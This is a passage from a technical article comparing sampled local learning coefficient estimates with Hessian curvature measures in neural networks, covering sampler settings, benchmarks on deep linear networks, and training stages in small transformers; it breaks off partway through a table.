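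### What an ideal sampler returns when the loss is quadratic

Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic, L(w) = L(w*) + ½·Σ hᵢxᵢ², where xᵢ is the displacement from w* along the Hessian's ith eigenvector. The exponent of the sampling distribution is then −½·Σ (nβhᵢ + γ)·xᵢ², plus a constant. Each xᵢ therefore follows its own Gaussian distribution, with mean zero and variance 1/(nβhᵢ + γ). The average excess loss is ½·Σ hᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ), and multiplying it by nβ gives

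λ̂ = ½ · Σ nβhᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ)

In this case λ̂ depends only on the Hessian's eigenvalues and the ratio γ/(nβ). Cai published a more general formula that allows for a slope at w*. It reduces to this one when the slope is set to zero and the loss at w* is subtracted.

The sum is MacKay's effective dimension with cutoff s = γ/(nβ), so λ̂ is half a soft count of the eigenvalues above that cutoff. Here nβhᵢ measures how tightly the data constrain the parameters along direction i, and γ measures how tightly the prior does. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) interprets the effective dimension as the number of directions that the data determine. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) uses the effective dimension of the Hessian as a proxy for the number of parameters the data have determined.

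Some theory also connects effective dimension itself to performance on unseen data. *Distribution-Dependent Analysis of Gibbs-ERM Principle* (2019) considers parameters drawn at random with a preference for low loss, much as in LLC estimation. If the Hessian doesn't change too quickly near the minimizer, a version of the effective dimension controls their expected loss on new data. So if λ̂ predicts generalization in an experiment, it may do so because it measures effective dimension, with no contribution from quartic or higher-order degeneracy.

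The formula has two simple limits. When γ is far below nβhᵢ for every nonzero eigenvalue, each of these eigenvalues contributes about ½, so λ̂ is about r/2, the exact λ of a quadratic loss. When γ is far above nβhᵢ for every eigenvalue, the denominators are all close to γ, so λ̂ is about (nβ/2γ) times the trace. The spring alone then determines where the samples fall, and sampling amounts to adding Gaussian noise of variance 1/γ to every parameter, which raises the loss in proportion to the trace.

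### Which eigenvalues λ̂ responds to

Wang and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 200, so the cutoff is about 6.7. If a network had only four eigenvalues, 100, 10, 1 and 0.1, they would contribute 0.94, 0.60, 0.13 and 0.01 to the sum, and λ̂ would be half their sum, about 0.84. Both limiting formulas give much larger values, 2 for half the rank and 8.3 for the trace formula.

| Eigenvalues | Trace | Top eigenvalue | Half the rank | λ̂ |
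|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 10, 1, 0.1 | 111.1 | 100 | 2 | 0.84 |
| 200, 10, 1, 0.1 | 211.1 | 200 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and a hundred more of size 1 | 211.1 | 100 | 52 | 7.36 |

Doubling the top eigenvalue raises the trace by 90% but λ̂ by less than 2%, because that direction already contributes nearly the maximum to λ̂. Adding a hundred eigenvalues of size 1 raises the trace by the same amount but makes λ̂ almost nine times as large. If the steepest few directions change during training while the rest of the spectrum stays the same, the trace and top eigenvalue will change and λ̂ barely will. The opposite happens when many small eigenvalues grow together. Either kind of disagreement can occur in a network with a perfectly quadratic loss.

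Changing γ moves the estimate for the same network between the two limits. With the original four eigenvalues, λ̂ is 1.77 at γ = 2, close to half the rank. At γ = 20,000 it is 0.073, compared with 0.083 from the trace formula. So estimates made at different settings are not comparable, even for the same network.

This affects how the three solutions of the regression problem in the previous section compare. Their exact λ values are 7 at minimizer A, 10.5 at B and 7 at C. At nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the quadratic formula gives 1.76, 2.57 and 1.46. All their nonzero eigenvalues are 2 or 4, below the cutoff, so these estimates are nearly proportional to the traces of 32, 46 and 26. A therefore appears more complex than C, although their exact λ values are equal. Rescaling also changes λ̂, but not the exact λ. Doubling U and halving V at minimizer A raises λ̂ by 10%, from 1.76 to 1.93, and the trace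 by 66%.

The cutoff also affects comparisons with the estimated rank. Wang and colleagues estimate rank using a fixed threshold of 500, which is 75 times the cutoff of 6.7 implied by their sampler settings. An eigenvalue of 100 therefore contributes almost fully to λ̂ but nothing to the rank. The two estimates would count different sets of directions even if both were free of error.

When localization is strong and the eigenvalues are small, the method for computing λ̂ also estimates the Hessian trace, so agreement between the two would give no information about degeneracy beyond the Hessian. Wang and colleagues argue that agreement is informative because the methods are so different: λ̂ is computed from gradients at many points, and the trace from second derivatives at a single point. This difference does make it unlikely that both suffer the same numerical error.

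### Where the formula stops working

Any difference between the exact λ and half the Hessian's rank comes from higher-order terms in the loss, and a stiff spring (large γ) can hide their effect. For the loss w⁴ in a single parameter, the exact λ is 1/4 and the Hessian is zero. An ideal sampler with nβ = 30 returns about 0.235 at γ = 1, but only 0.002 at γ = 200, because the spring keeps w too close to zero for the loss to rise noticeably. With a steeper loss of 1,000·w⁴, it returns 0.17 at γ = 200.

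In a wide network, many weak terms can add up. Take a hidden unit whose incoming weights q and outgoing weights p are all zero, and suppose the loss near this point is ‖p‖²·‖q‖². The Hessian is again zero. With two incoming and nine outgoing weights, as in the remainder at minimizer C, the exact λ is 1 and a sampler with nβ = 30 and γ = 200 returns about 0.01. With 256 of each, the exact λ is 128 and the sampler returns roughly 29, which is well below 128 but far above the zero that the quadratic formula gives. The sampler moves each weight by only about 0.07 along flat directions, but across three million weights the total distance can reach about 120, so a network's loss may not stay quadratic over the region the sampler explores.

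Away from a minimum, some eigenvalues are negative and make negative contributions to λ̂. At the same settings, an eigenvalue of −3 contributes −0.41 and one of −6 contributes −4.5. At −6.7, the loss pushes the sampler away from w* as strongly as the spring pulls it back, and for more negative eigenvalues the quadratic model has no valid sampling distribution. The sampler may still stay within bounds because the real loss eventually curves back up, but the Hessian at w* no longer determines where it goes.

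A finite step size spreads the samples too widely, mostly in the steepest directions. It multiplies each direction's contribution by 1/(1 − a/2), where a = (η/2)·(nβhᵢ + γ). Cai confirmed this effect on the loss u², for which an ideal sampler with a negligible spring returns 0.5. The calculated values are 0.526 at one step size and 0.556 at twice that size, and the sampler returned 0.528 and 0.555, respectively.

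The correction can be much larger in practice. Wang and colleagues report a step size of 0.001. With the four eigenvalues above, this makes a equal to 1.6 in the steepest direction, which multiplies that direction's contribution by five and raises λ̂ from 0.84 to 2.76. Doubling the top eigenvalue hardly affects an ideal sampler, but at this step size it would make the walk diverge. Reducing the step size to 0.0001 lowers λ̂ to 0.89, which removes most of the increase. A sampler with large steps can therefore be sensitive to sharpness for purely numerical reasons.

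Under the quadratic model, a sampler with a step size of 0.001 diverges if any eigenvalue exceeds about 127. But Wang and colleagues measured a largest eigenvalue of about 5,000 in their training run and still obtained usable estimates. The loss may rise much more slowly than quadratically a short distance from w*, or the measured eigenvalue may overstate the curvature in the region the sampler explored. In either case, the quadratic formula can't accurately describe their sampler in the steepest directions.

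Noise in the batch gradients spreads the samples out further. Near a good fit, gradients tend to vary most between examples in the directions where the loss is steepest, so this noise too is likely to give large eigenvalues extra weight.

Researchers could measure how much of λ̂ comes from the Hessian alone. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature, which Yao and colleagues describe, estimates the Hessian's whole eigenvalue distribution from Hessian-vector products. Putting that distribution into the quadratic formula, with the sampler's nβ and γ, would give the λ̂ expected from curvature. If the sampled λ̂ differed from this value, and the difference persisted with smaller steps, larger batches and longer chains, the sampled λ̂ would depend on more than the Hessian at w*.

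## How accurate are the estimates where the answer is known or bounded?

Deep linear networks have an exact formula for λ even when they are very large, so they provide the most direct check on λ̂. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no activation function between them. This is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, their product. Many different sets of matrices have the same product, so the network's minima are highly degenerate. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the smallest λ among all the weight settings that fit a given target.

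### Deep linear networks

Lau and colleagues ran SGLD on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters and compared λ̂ with the smallest λ. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the weights in this test were generated at random, and that λ at a random solution can be higher than the smallest λ. In the regression problem with three minimizers, for example, the smallest λ is 7, but λ at minimizer B is 10.5. If estimates at B were compared with 7, a correct estimate would appear 50% too high, and one that was a third too low would appear correct.

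Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore built a benchmark that gives the exact λ at the point tested, for two kinds of solution. At a "special" solution, λ takes its smallest value. Each layer passes on only as many directions as the target needs, and a random change of basis then makes the weights look less artificial without changing λ. A "generic" solution can lie anywhere on the set of solutions and is usually less degenerate. Computing its λ requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which limits these networks to about 10,000 parameters. The special networks come in four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, with 2 to 40 layers.

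The special solutions test whether λ̂ captures degeneracy that the Hessian does not. With two layers of width 100 and a target of rank 20, the Hessian has rank 3,600. A sampler that responded only to the number of curved directions would return half that rank, 1,800, but Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 4,200.

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers: plain SGLD, two versions that adapt the step size for each parameter (as the optimizers RMSProp and Adam do), and two that add momentum (SGHMC and SGNHT). Each estimate came from one chain of 50,000 steps, of which they discarded the first 90%.

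Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because λ̂ rises with step size, and an average estimate that goes from too low to too high has to pass through the correct value. With plain SGLD, many chains also diverged at the step sizes with the smallest average error. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less from network to network. Their advantage was clearest at 10 million parameters, narrower at 100 million and less certain at 100,000. Adaptive steps probably help because steep directions need smaller steps than flat ones.

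Many applications need only the order of two values, so Hitchcock and Hoogland also counted how often a pair of estimates had the same order as the true values. The RMSProp and Adam versions again did best in the larger networks, and they ordered networks well even at step sizes too small for accurate values. But this was a fairly easy test. In the smallest class, widths run from 50 to 500 and λ grows roughly with the square of the width, so the true values can differ a hundredfold, whereas two checkpoints of one network may differ by only a few percent.

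**Degree of degeneracy.** In the small networks, plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at generic solutions but low ones at special solutions, and larger steps mostly produced more numerical failures. The RMSProp and Adam versions gave consistently high estimates at generic solutions, which Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain. The two momentum samplers did best across both kinds of solution. If a sampler's error depends on how degenerate the solution is, it can shrink or exaggerate a real difference between two networks.

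Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that deep linear networks don't show every kind of degeneracy. In these networks λ is always half the codimension of the set of solutions (the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set). In other models λ can be lower. For example, the one-parameter loss w⁴ has its only minimum at w = 0, so half the codimension is 1/2, but λ is 1/4. The benchmark therefore covers points where surfaces of solutions cross, such as minimizer C, but not losses that are quartic all along the set of solutions. Graziani's squaring unit shows that nonlinear networks can have such losses.

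Accuracy on the benchmark also does not carry over to samplers with much stronger localization. The benchmark used nβ ≈ 72,000 and γ = 1, whereas Wang and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 200 for a language model. In the two-layer example, with standardized inputs and without the random change of basis, samples constrained only by the spring at γ = 200 would have an average loss of 45, and the pull toward low loss can only reduce this. An ideal sampler at nβ = 30 would therefore return an estimate of at most 30 × 45 = 1,350, less than a third of the true λ.

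### Hessian eigenvalues in small nonlinear networks

For nonlinear networks, λ usually has no formula, but by the rank theorem 2λ is at least the Hessian's rank. Muta and Imaizumi checked whether estimates from small GELU and ReLU networks with three inputs and one output fit this bound. Two of the networks had a single hidden layer, one with five units and the other with ten, and a third had five layers of three to seven units.

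They gave each network five parameter settings at which it outputs zero for every input. In the last hidden layer, some units had zero incoming weights and the rest had zero outgoing weights, and the number of each kind varied between settings. The other weights were random. They used 1,024 random inputs, nβ of about 148 and γ = 1, and ran SGLD for 2,500 steps, discarding the first 750.

In the GELU networks, 2λ̂ roughly bounded the number of large eigenvalues, with some fluctuations. The eigenvalues decreased gradually toward zero, so the exact rank was hard to determine. Muta and Imaizumi suggest using 2λ̂ to decide which eigenvalues to ignore.

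Some of the exact values for the five-unit GELU network can be worked out by hand. A unit with zero outgoing weight adds one curved direction, because changing that weight changes the output. Units with zero incoming weights add three curved directions in total, however many there are, because GELU is nearly linear around zero and there are only three inputs. When two units have zero incoming weights, their effects can cancel to first order in three ways. The loss rises quartically along each of these three directions, so each adds 1/4 to λ.

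| Units with zero incoming weights | Hessian rank | 2λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.5 |

The theorem does not guarantee anything about 2λ̂. In the quadratic formula, each nonzero eigenvalue adds less than 1 to 2λ̂, so an ideal sampler on a quadratic loss always gives a 2λ̂ below the rank. With Muta and Imaizumi's settings, eigenvalues of 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 would add 0.99, 0.94, 0.60, 0.13 and 0.01, giving a 2λ̂ of 2.67 when the rank is 5.

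A short chain lowers the estimate further. At the step size used, 0.0003, samples take about 3,300 steps to spread out along a flat direction, which is more steps than the whole chain contains.

The quadratic formula also explains the GELU result without the theorem. With these settings, 2λ̂ is a soft count of the eigenvalues above about 0.007, so it should be close to the number of large eigenvalues even if λ is exactly half the rank. The agreement suggests that the sampler works roughly as expected, but it does not test the inequality between λ and the rank.

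The ReLU results did not clearly support the bound. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, and Muta and Imaizumi's settings put the incoming weights of some units exactly at zero. Those units then feed zero into ReLU for every input, and ReLU has no derivative at zero. The computed Hessian therefore depends on the slope the software assigns there, and may not describe how the loss rises near those weights.

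### Estimates that depend on the sampler's settings

*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) shows how fragile λ̂ can be in trained networks. Its networks are small transformers trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock.

Shirodkar tried a grid of 25 sampler settings on a squared-ReLU network before estimating the whole model's learning coefficient at 116.7 ± 2.2. For a GELU network, fixed settings without such tuning gave 157 ± 57, and the chains disagreed. In the squared-ReLU network, the estimate for one block of weights was stable at 147 ± 2, but the estimates for a single inactive hidden unit were negative and did not converge under any settings tried.

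The block's estimate is higher than the whole model's. This can't happen with an ideal sampler on a quadratic loss under the same settings, because letting more weights vary can only raise λ̂. Either the settings differed or the loss was far from quadratic in the region sampled, so the block's value is not a share of the whole model's.

The failure on a single unit is less surprising, because its contribution to λ should be very small. Shirodkar measures this contribution without sampling. The method finds a "dead" direction, in which the network no longer responds to small changes, and moves the weights a distance t along it. If the output changes as tᵏ, where k is called the order, the loss changes as t²ᵏ and the direction alone has a λ of 1/(2k). When the incoming and outgoing weights of a squared-ReLU unit are all zero, growing them together changes the output as t³, so k = 3 and λ =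 1/6. At nβ = 30, that would correspond to an average excess loss of 0.006, which noise or a slight slope could easily hide.

Shirodkar's method recovered the correct order in constructed networks with k = 2, 3 and 4. In trained linear networks with three, four and five layers, where the order should equal the depth, it gave 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07. But combining orders measured one direction at a time can give the wrong learning coefficient, λ. For two 2-by-2 matrices whose product should be zero, this gives λ = 4, while the exact value is 3/2.

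The order of a dead direction is also a poor predictor of λ̂ for a whole block. Shirodkar trained a one-block transformer with seven optimizers or optimizer variants, with three random seeds each. SGD and AdamW both left a dead direction of order 3, but the median λ̂ for the block's feed-forward layers was 756 with SGD and 23 with AdamW. Shirodkar attributes the difference to weight decay, which shrinks weights during training and had compressed the AdamW network but not the SGD network.

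Effective dimension tracked λ̂ more closely. Shirodkar computed it from an approximation to the Fisher information matrix, which is close to the Hessian when a network fits its data well. Across the seven optimizers, its rank correlation with λ̂ was 0.82 for the feed-forward layers and 0.79 for attention. A plain count of directions had a correlation of only 0.29. The quadratic formula predicts this because it makes λ̂ half an effective dimension.

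The evidence is limited, though. One of the seven feed-forward blocks had stopped responding to its input and scored near zero on both measures. Without it, the published medians give a correlation of 0.71 across six networks. The magnitudes also differ widely. The effective-dimension estimates were 65 for SGD and 20 for AdamW, a ratio of about three instead of thirty.

Shirodkar found no single setting that gave positive estimates for all 18 checkpoints in a set, and so tuned each one separately, with γ at either 10 or 100. Seven still gave no usable estimate. When eigenvalues are small, a tenfold change in γ can change λ̂ almost tenfold for the same network, so differences between separately tuned checkpoints may partly reflect the tuning.

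### Correcting for noise in the loss

The standard estimator subtracts the loss at w*, which makes it unreliable when w* is not a minimum. Cai builds on an alternative that Toru Imai proposed in 2019, which uses the variance of the loss along the chain. When the low-loss volume follows ε^λ exactly, this variance is λ/(nβ)², so multiplying it by (nβ)² also gives λ. Subtracting a constant from the loss does not change its variance, so this estimator does not need the loss at w*.

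The drawback is sensitivity to batch noise. Researchers usually evaluate the loss on small batches, and the resulting noise mostly cancels in the average loss but adds to the variance, which is then multiplied by (nβ)². Cai's correction evaluates the loss on several batches at the same parameters, estimates the noise from the spread of the results, and subtracts its contribution.

Cai tested the correction on two losses for which λ is exactly 1/2, with nβ = 10,000 and artificial noise. For u², the variance estimate was 6.83 before the correction and 0.58 after it. The finite step size raises the expected value to 0.55, which accounts for most of the remaining excess. For u²v², the estimate fell from 6.68 to 0.43.

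The value of 0.43 is close to the figure of about 0.42 that an ideal sampler would return at these settings. The shortfall from 1/2 comes from the logarithm in the volume law and shrinks slowly as nβ grows. According to Cai's formulas, the standard estimate with the same localization would reach 0.48 only at an nβ of about 4 × 10¹⁹.

Cai then applied the correction to the five digit-recognition networks from the previous section. The table gives averages over the five networks, and every row uses the same kind of sampler run.

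| Estimate | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss minus loss at the checkpoint (standard λ̂) | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Average loss minus lowest loss along the chain | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, corrected | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

The standard estimate rises throughout, the version that subtracts the lowest loss falls steadily, and the variance corrected for batch noise falls and then recovers. At epoch 40, batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected variance fell in all five networks, while the corrected variance rose in all five.

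Cai repeated the measurement at four localization widths spanning a factor of eight. The corrected variance at epoch 40 ranged from 65 to 840, so its size depended heavily on the width. Its pattern over training was more consistent, falling early in all 20 combinations of network and localization width and rising again in 19.

Even a stable shape may not reflect degeneracy. On a purely linear loss, the slope raises the variance estimate by exactly as much as it lowers the standard one. When Cai removed the linear part of the loss changes, the late rise remained in only 3 of the 20 combinations. Cai treats this as a rough diagnostic because the result varied greatly with localization width. The correction removes only noise from evaluating the loss, not errors from the step size, noisy gradients or short chains.

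### What a comparison can rest on

The absolute size of λ̂ is the least reliable basis for comparing it with the Hessian. In a trained nonlinear network, whether λ̂ is above or below half the estimated rank is weak evidence about degeneracy, because γ, nβ and the rank threshold can each affect the result.

Rankings by λ̂ are safer if every network has the same sampler settings, but they can still reverse when those settings change. Suppose one network has ten eigenvalues of 100, another has a hundred eigenvalues of 1, and nβ is 30. At γ = 200, the quadratic formula gives 4.7 for the first and 6.5 for the second. At γ = 2,000, it gives 3.0 and 0.7. Someone who finds that λ̂ and the trace rank two networks differently should therefore check whether the ranking by λ̂ holds at other values of γ.

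Following λ̂ over training in one network with one set of settings removes many sources of variation, but the choice of sampler still matters. When Hitchcock and Hoogland tracked single attention heads in a four-layer language model, the RMSProp version of SGLD gave consistent curves over training and plain SGLD did not. Plain SGLD could also return plausible but wrong values without any obvious warning, while the RMSProp version failed visibly when its steps were too large.

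Early in training, the slope of the loss at the checkpoint can dominate λ̂ but does not directly affect the Hessian trace. If λ̂ and the trace follow different trends at this stage, researchers need to rule out the slope as the cause before attributing the difference to degeneracy.

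## Do they mark the same training stages in a regression transformer?

In a small transformer trained on linear regression, the estimated LLC and the curvature moved together for only part of training. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025, a revision of their 2024 paper), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues divided the run into five stages, and the Hessian statistics showed only one of the four boundaries between them. This fits their expectation that curvature would be the less informative measure. But they compared the measures on a single training run and used the LLC to define the boundaries.

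### The network and its task

The network receives a list of up to eight examples, and each list has its own random vector t of four numbers. Each example pairs a random input x, also four numbers, with an output y equal to t·x plus noise of variance 0.125. The network predicts each y from its x and the examples before it, and the loss is the average squared error. Since t changes with every list, the network can't memorize it and must infer it from the examples, which is called in-context learning. Always predicting zero gives an expected loss of 4.125, while predicting t·x with the exact t would give 0.125.

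The transformer has 51,717 parameters and two blocks with four attention heads each. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 500,000 steps with the Adam optimizer, using new data at every step and no weight decay. The learning rate rose steadily for the first half of training and then fell. They saved 190 checkpoints, 100 at equal intervals and 90 at increasing intervals.

To estimate the LLC at each checkpoint, they ran ten SGLD chains of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each. The settings they list correspond to values of about 67 for both nβ and γ. They measured the Hessian's trace and top eigenvalues with PyHessian on 1,024 samples, but did not include the rank in the comparison.

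### Drawing boundaries from plateaus

Hoogland and colleagues use plateaus in λ̂ as stage boundaries. To find them, they smooth the curve of λ̂ over training by fitting a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model of a noisy curve, and compute its slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step. They count a plateau where the slope is zero, or where it comes closest to zero without reaching it, provided it is below a chosen tolerance.

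| Stage | Steps | Change in test loss | Change in λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 |
| 2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 |
| 3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 |
| 4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 |
| 5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 |

The signs in the last column show two kinds of boundary. λ̂ peaks at step 40,000 and reaches a low point at step 320,000, so its slope must pass through zero at both. At step 1,000 λ̂ only levels off between two rises, and at step 126,000 between two falls. Whether such a plateau counts as a boundary can depend on the tolerance and on the use of logarithmic time. The slope with respect to log t is t times the ordinary slope, so the same change per step gives a slope 126 times as large at step 126,000 as at step 1,000. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to these choices, and to the smoothing and checkpoint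 spacing.

In stage 1 the network learns to predict values near zero whatever the examples are, which is the best it can do without using them. In stage 2 it acquires in-context learning. During stages 3 and 4 it keeps improving on typical lists but gets worse on lists with unusually large inputs. Over the same period, many weights in its final normalization layer shrink to zero. This layer rescales each dimension of the network's internal signal, so its prediction ends up depending on a handful of dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant changes in stage 5.

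### Where the two measures part

λ̂ and the curvature rose together early in stage 2. The curvature began to fall near step 20,000, while λ̂ kept rising until step 40,000. Both fell in the first part of stage 3. The curvature began to rise again near step 120,000, but λ̂ continued to fall.

The curvature changed direction twice, but only the turn near step 120,000 is close to a stage boundary. The boundary that the Hessian statistics show is therefore presumably the one at step 126,000, where λ̂ temporarily stopped changing but did not reverse.

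These opposite movements rule out the possibility that localization was strong enough to make λ̂ proportional to the trace. The sampler settings were the same throughout, so the two would then have risen and fallen together.

The learning rate may have influenced the curvature. Larger steps make an optimizer less stable in steep directions and can drive it toward flatter regions. That might help explain why the curvature fell after step 20,000, but it began to rise again near step 120,000, while the learning rate was still increasing. The learning rate peaked at step 250,000, which is not close to any of the four boundaries.

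### Do the largest eigenvalues explain the difference?

Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the largest eigenvalues dominate the Hessian statistics and hide the finer degeneracy that determines the LLC. The quadratic formula for λ̂ can be used to test this. When nβ equals γ, the cutoff is 1, and an eigenvalue h adds ½·h/(h + 1) to the estimate. An eigenvalue of 100 therefore adds 0.495, an eigenvalue of 1 adds 0.25, and an eigenvalue of 0.1 adds 0.045.

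At a minimum, no direction can add more than 1/2. The rise of 149 in stage 2 would therefore require at least 298 directions to gain curvature, far more than the few steepest ones. The formula also allows the trace to fall while λ̂ rises. Suppose five eigenvalues drop from 100 to 40 while two hundred others grow from 0.1 to 0.5:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue | 100 | 40 |
| Trace | 520 | 300 |
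| λ̂ from the quadratic formula | 11.6 | 35.8 |

So the explanation is plausible, but it doesn't require any degeneracy beyond the Hessian, since the loss in this example is exactly quadratic. Under the quadratic model, λ̂ can rise only if some eigenvalue rises. Between steps 20,000 and 40,000, either some of the smaller eigenvalues grew or higher-order terms in the loss became more important. The trace and top eigenvalues aren't enough to tell which happened, but an estimate of the whole spectrum at a few checkpoints on either side of step 20,000 could be.

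The later fall in λ̂ is similarly ambiguous. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the shrinking normalization weights explain part of it, because weights that feed into a discarded dimension no longer affect the output. They note that this argument strictly requires the normalization weights to reach exactly zero. The exact λ would not change until the dimension's influence on the prediction reached zero, but λ̂ can fall much sooner. If that influence shrinks tenfold, the curvature along weights that feed only into that dimension shrinks a hundredfold. An eigenvalue of 10 would become 0.1, and its contribution to λ̂ would fall from 0.45 to 0.045.

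The same process might explain the rising curvature. When the prediction depends on fewer dimensions, the output may become more sensitive to each one, which would raise the largest eigenvalues while many smaller ones disappear. This is speculative, because nobody has matched the eigenvalues in this run to particular weights.

### Which boundaries have independent support?

Hoogland and colleagues define the stage boundaries as plateaus in λ̂, which favors the LLC over the Hessian in this comparison. If they had used turning points in the curvature instead, they would have drawn boundaries near steps 20,000 and 120,000, and the LLC has no plateau near step 20,000. A boundary that doesn't appear in the Hessian counts against it only if the network's behavior or internal structure also changes there.

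| LLC boundary | Nearest reported turn in curvature | Other changes nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | Predictions come closest to zero; in-context learning begins |
| 40,000 | 20,000 | Embeddings start to lose dimensions before the boundary; normalization weights reach zero after it |
| 126,000 | 120,000 | Decline on very large inputs ends near 130,000; normalization weights start to collapse in earlier layers |
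| 320,000 | None | Performance on unusual inputs levels off |

The boundary at **step 1,000** has the best support. The average squared prediction reaches its lowest value, about 0.1, shortly afterward, and the network then starts to use the examples. The Hessian statistics miss a real change here, but the test loss also shows this boundary, so the LLC isn't needed to find it. The network is also probably not at a minimum of the loss, since its loss is about to fall by more than 2, and neither the LLC nor the Hessian statistics have their usual interpretation away from a minimum.

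Step 40,000 is harder to defend as a stage boundary. The loss marks it too, because nearly all of the improvement comes before it, but several of the dated changes in behavior come much earlier. Hoogland and colleagues measured how much the network's predictions improve between the fourth and eighth inputs in a list, and this improvement stopped growing at around step 23,000. At about that step, the network also stopped recovering on moderately large inputs, and its predictions for extremely large ones began to move back toward zero.

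All of these changes are closer to the curvature's peak near 20,000 than to the LLC's peak at 40,000. The embedding matrix, which converts inputs and outputs into the network's internal signal, also began to lose one of its five dimensions in the second half of stage 2. The rise in λ̂ slowed when this loss began, but a slower rise doesn't count as a boundary under the plateau method. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that performance on extreme inputs may reveal further substages within stages 2 and 3.

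Both measures support a stage boundary at **step 126,000**. Between about 75,000 and 130,000 steps, the network's performance on large inputs got worse. After stage 3, the collapse of normalization weights spread from the output to earlier layers, most clearly to the normalization layer before the first attention block.

The boundary at **step 320,000** has the weakest support. Performance on unusual inputs is roughly constant from then on, so the boundary may mark the end of a change. But λ̂ rises by only 3.56 in the remaining 180,000 steps. Such a small rise is weak evidence of a new stage, because the estimates depend most visibly on the sampler's random seed late in training.

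The Hessian therefore clearly misses the boundary at step 1,000 and possibly the one at 320,000. The turn near step 20,000 suggests that curvature can also mark a change that the LLC boundaries leave out. The search for supporting evidence favored the LLC too, because Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes in behavior and structure to validate the LLC stages. With enough measures to choose from, some are likely to change near any given step.

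Hoogland and colleagues trained the regression transformer from five random seeds and found similar LLC stages each time, but they show the Hessian statistics for only one run. The similarity across seeds is therefore evidence that the LLC stages are reproducible, but not that the Hessian statistics regularly fail to show them. Repeating the comparison on more runs would help separate real agreement from coincidence.

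### Later work in other settings

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a small language model and found more agreement. They concluded that the Hessian trace contains developmental information related to that in the LLC, though the LLC was clearer.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) tracks the trace alongside the LLC in networks that suddenly generalize long after fitting their training data. It treats a falling trace near a minimum as a sign that the basin is broadening, which the LLC is also meant to capture. This agreement cannot be assumed in general, because the regression transformer's λ̂ fell after step 120,000 while its curvature rose.

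A study of reinforcement learning avoids the circularity, although it reports no Hessian measurements. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained networks to move a mouse through a grid to a piece of cheese. The cheese could be anywhere in 60% of episodes and was in the top left corner in the rest. They used regret instead of a loss, where regret is the difference between the best achievable reward and the network's average reward.

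They defined the phases of training by what the mouse does. In phase 1 it moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is. In phase 2 it heads for the top left corner and passes through the cheese if it can on the way. In phase 3 it takes a shortest path to the cheese. They counted a network as in a phase when its action probabilities were close enough to that phase's pattern, so they located the transitions without using the LLC.

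Across 25 runs, λ̂ averaged 28 in phase 1, 126 in phase 2 and 329 in phase 3. It rose rapidly at the transitions, while the overall size of the weights increased steadily. The LLC can thus track changes in behavior that researchers identified without it, which strengthens the case for using it to find stages. It is unknown whether the trace or top eigenvalue would have jumped at the same transitions.

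In these runs, regret also drops sharply at each transition, so it would reveal the phases without the LLC. Elliott and colleagues therefore made a second set of estimates using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. On those episodes, the behaviors of phases 2 and 3 are both optimal, so regret doesn't distinguish them. λ̂ still frequently spiked or changed slope at the transition between these phases, but the estimates varied much more within and between runs.

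## Do they mark the same stages in a small language model and its attention heads?

In a small language model, the Hessian trace follows the estimated LLC more closely than curvature did in the regression transformer. The trace shows two of the four stage boundaries found with the LLC, and it partly separates the attention heads by function. Wang and colleagues also compared the LLC with the trace of the Fisher information matrix and with the Hessian's approximate rank. They made these comparisons on one training run, mostly by eye. Some of the agreement may come from their sampler settings, which can make the LLC estimate depend mainly on curvature.

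### The network, its heads and its stages

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. This one is a transformer with about three million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current position, and training determines which tokens it draws from. The network has no feed-forward layers, which most transformers place after each attention layer. Training lasted about 50,000 steps on text from the Pile, a large public dataset.

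Wang and colleagues sorted the 16 heads by what they do at the end of training:

- Two **previous-token heads** attend to the token just before the current one.
- One **current-token head** attends almost entirely to the current token.
- Two **induction heads** continue repeated sequences. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head helps to predict "Lovelace" after the next "Ada".
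- Eleven **multigram heads** help to predict common phrases such as "Chamber of Commerce", including phrases with gaps such as "prevent … from".

Hoogland and colleagues defined the five stages, again placing the boundaries at plateaus in λ̂ for the whole network, so only the Hessian trace can fail to show a boundary.

| Boundary | What the network learns next | Whole-network Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|
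| Stage 1 to 2 | Common phrases, after pairs of adjacent tokens | Shows the boundary |
| Stage 2 to 3 | Previous-token heads | Does not show it |
| Stage 3 to 4 | Induction heads | Shows the boundary |
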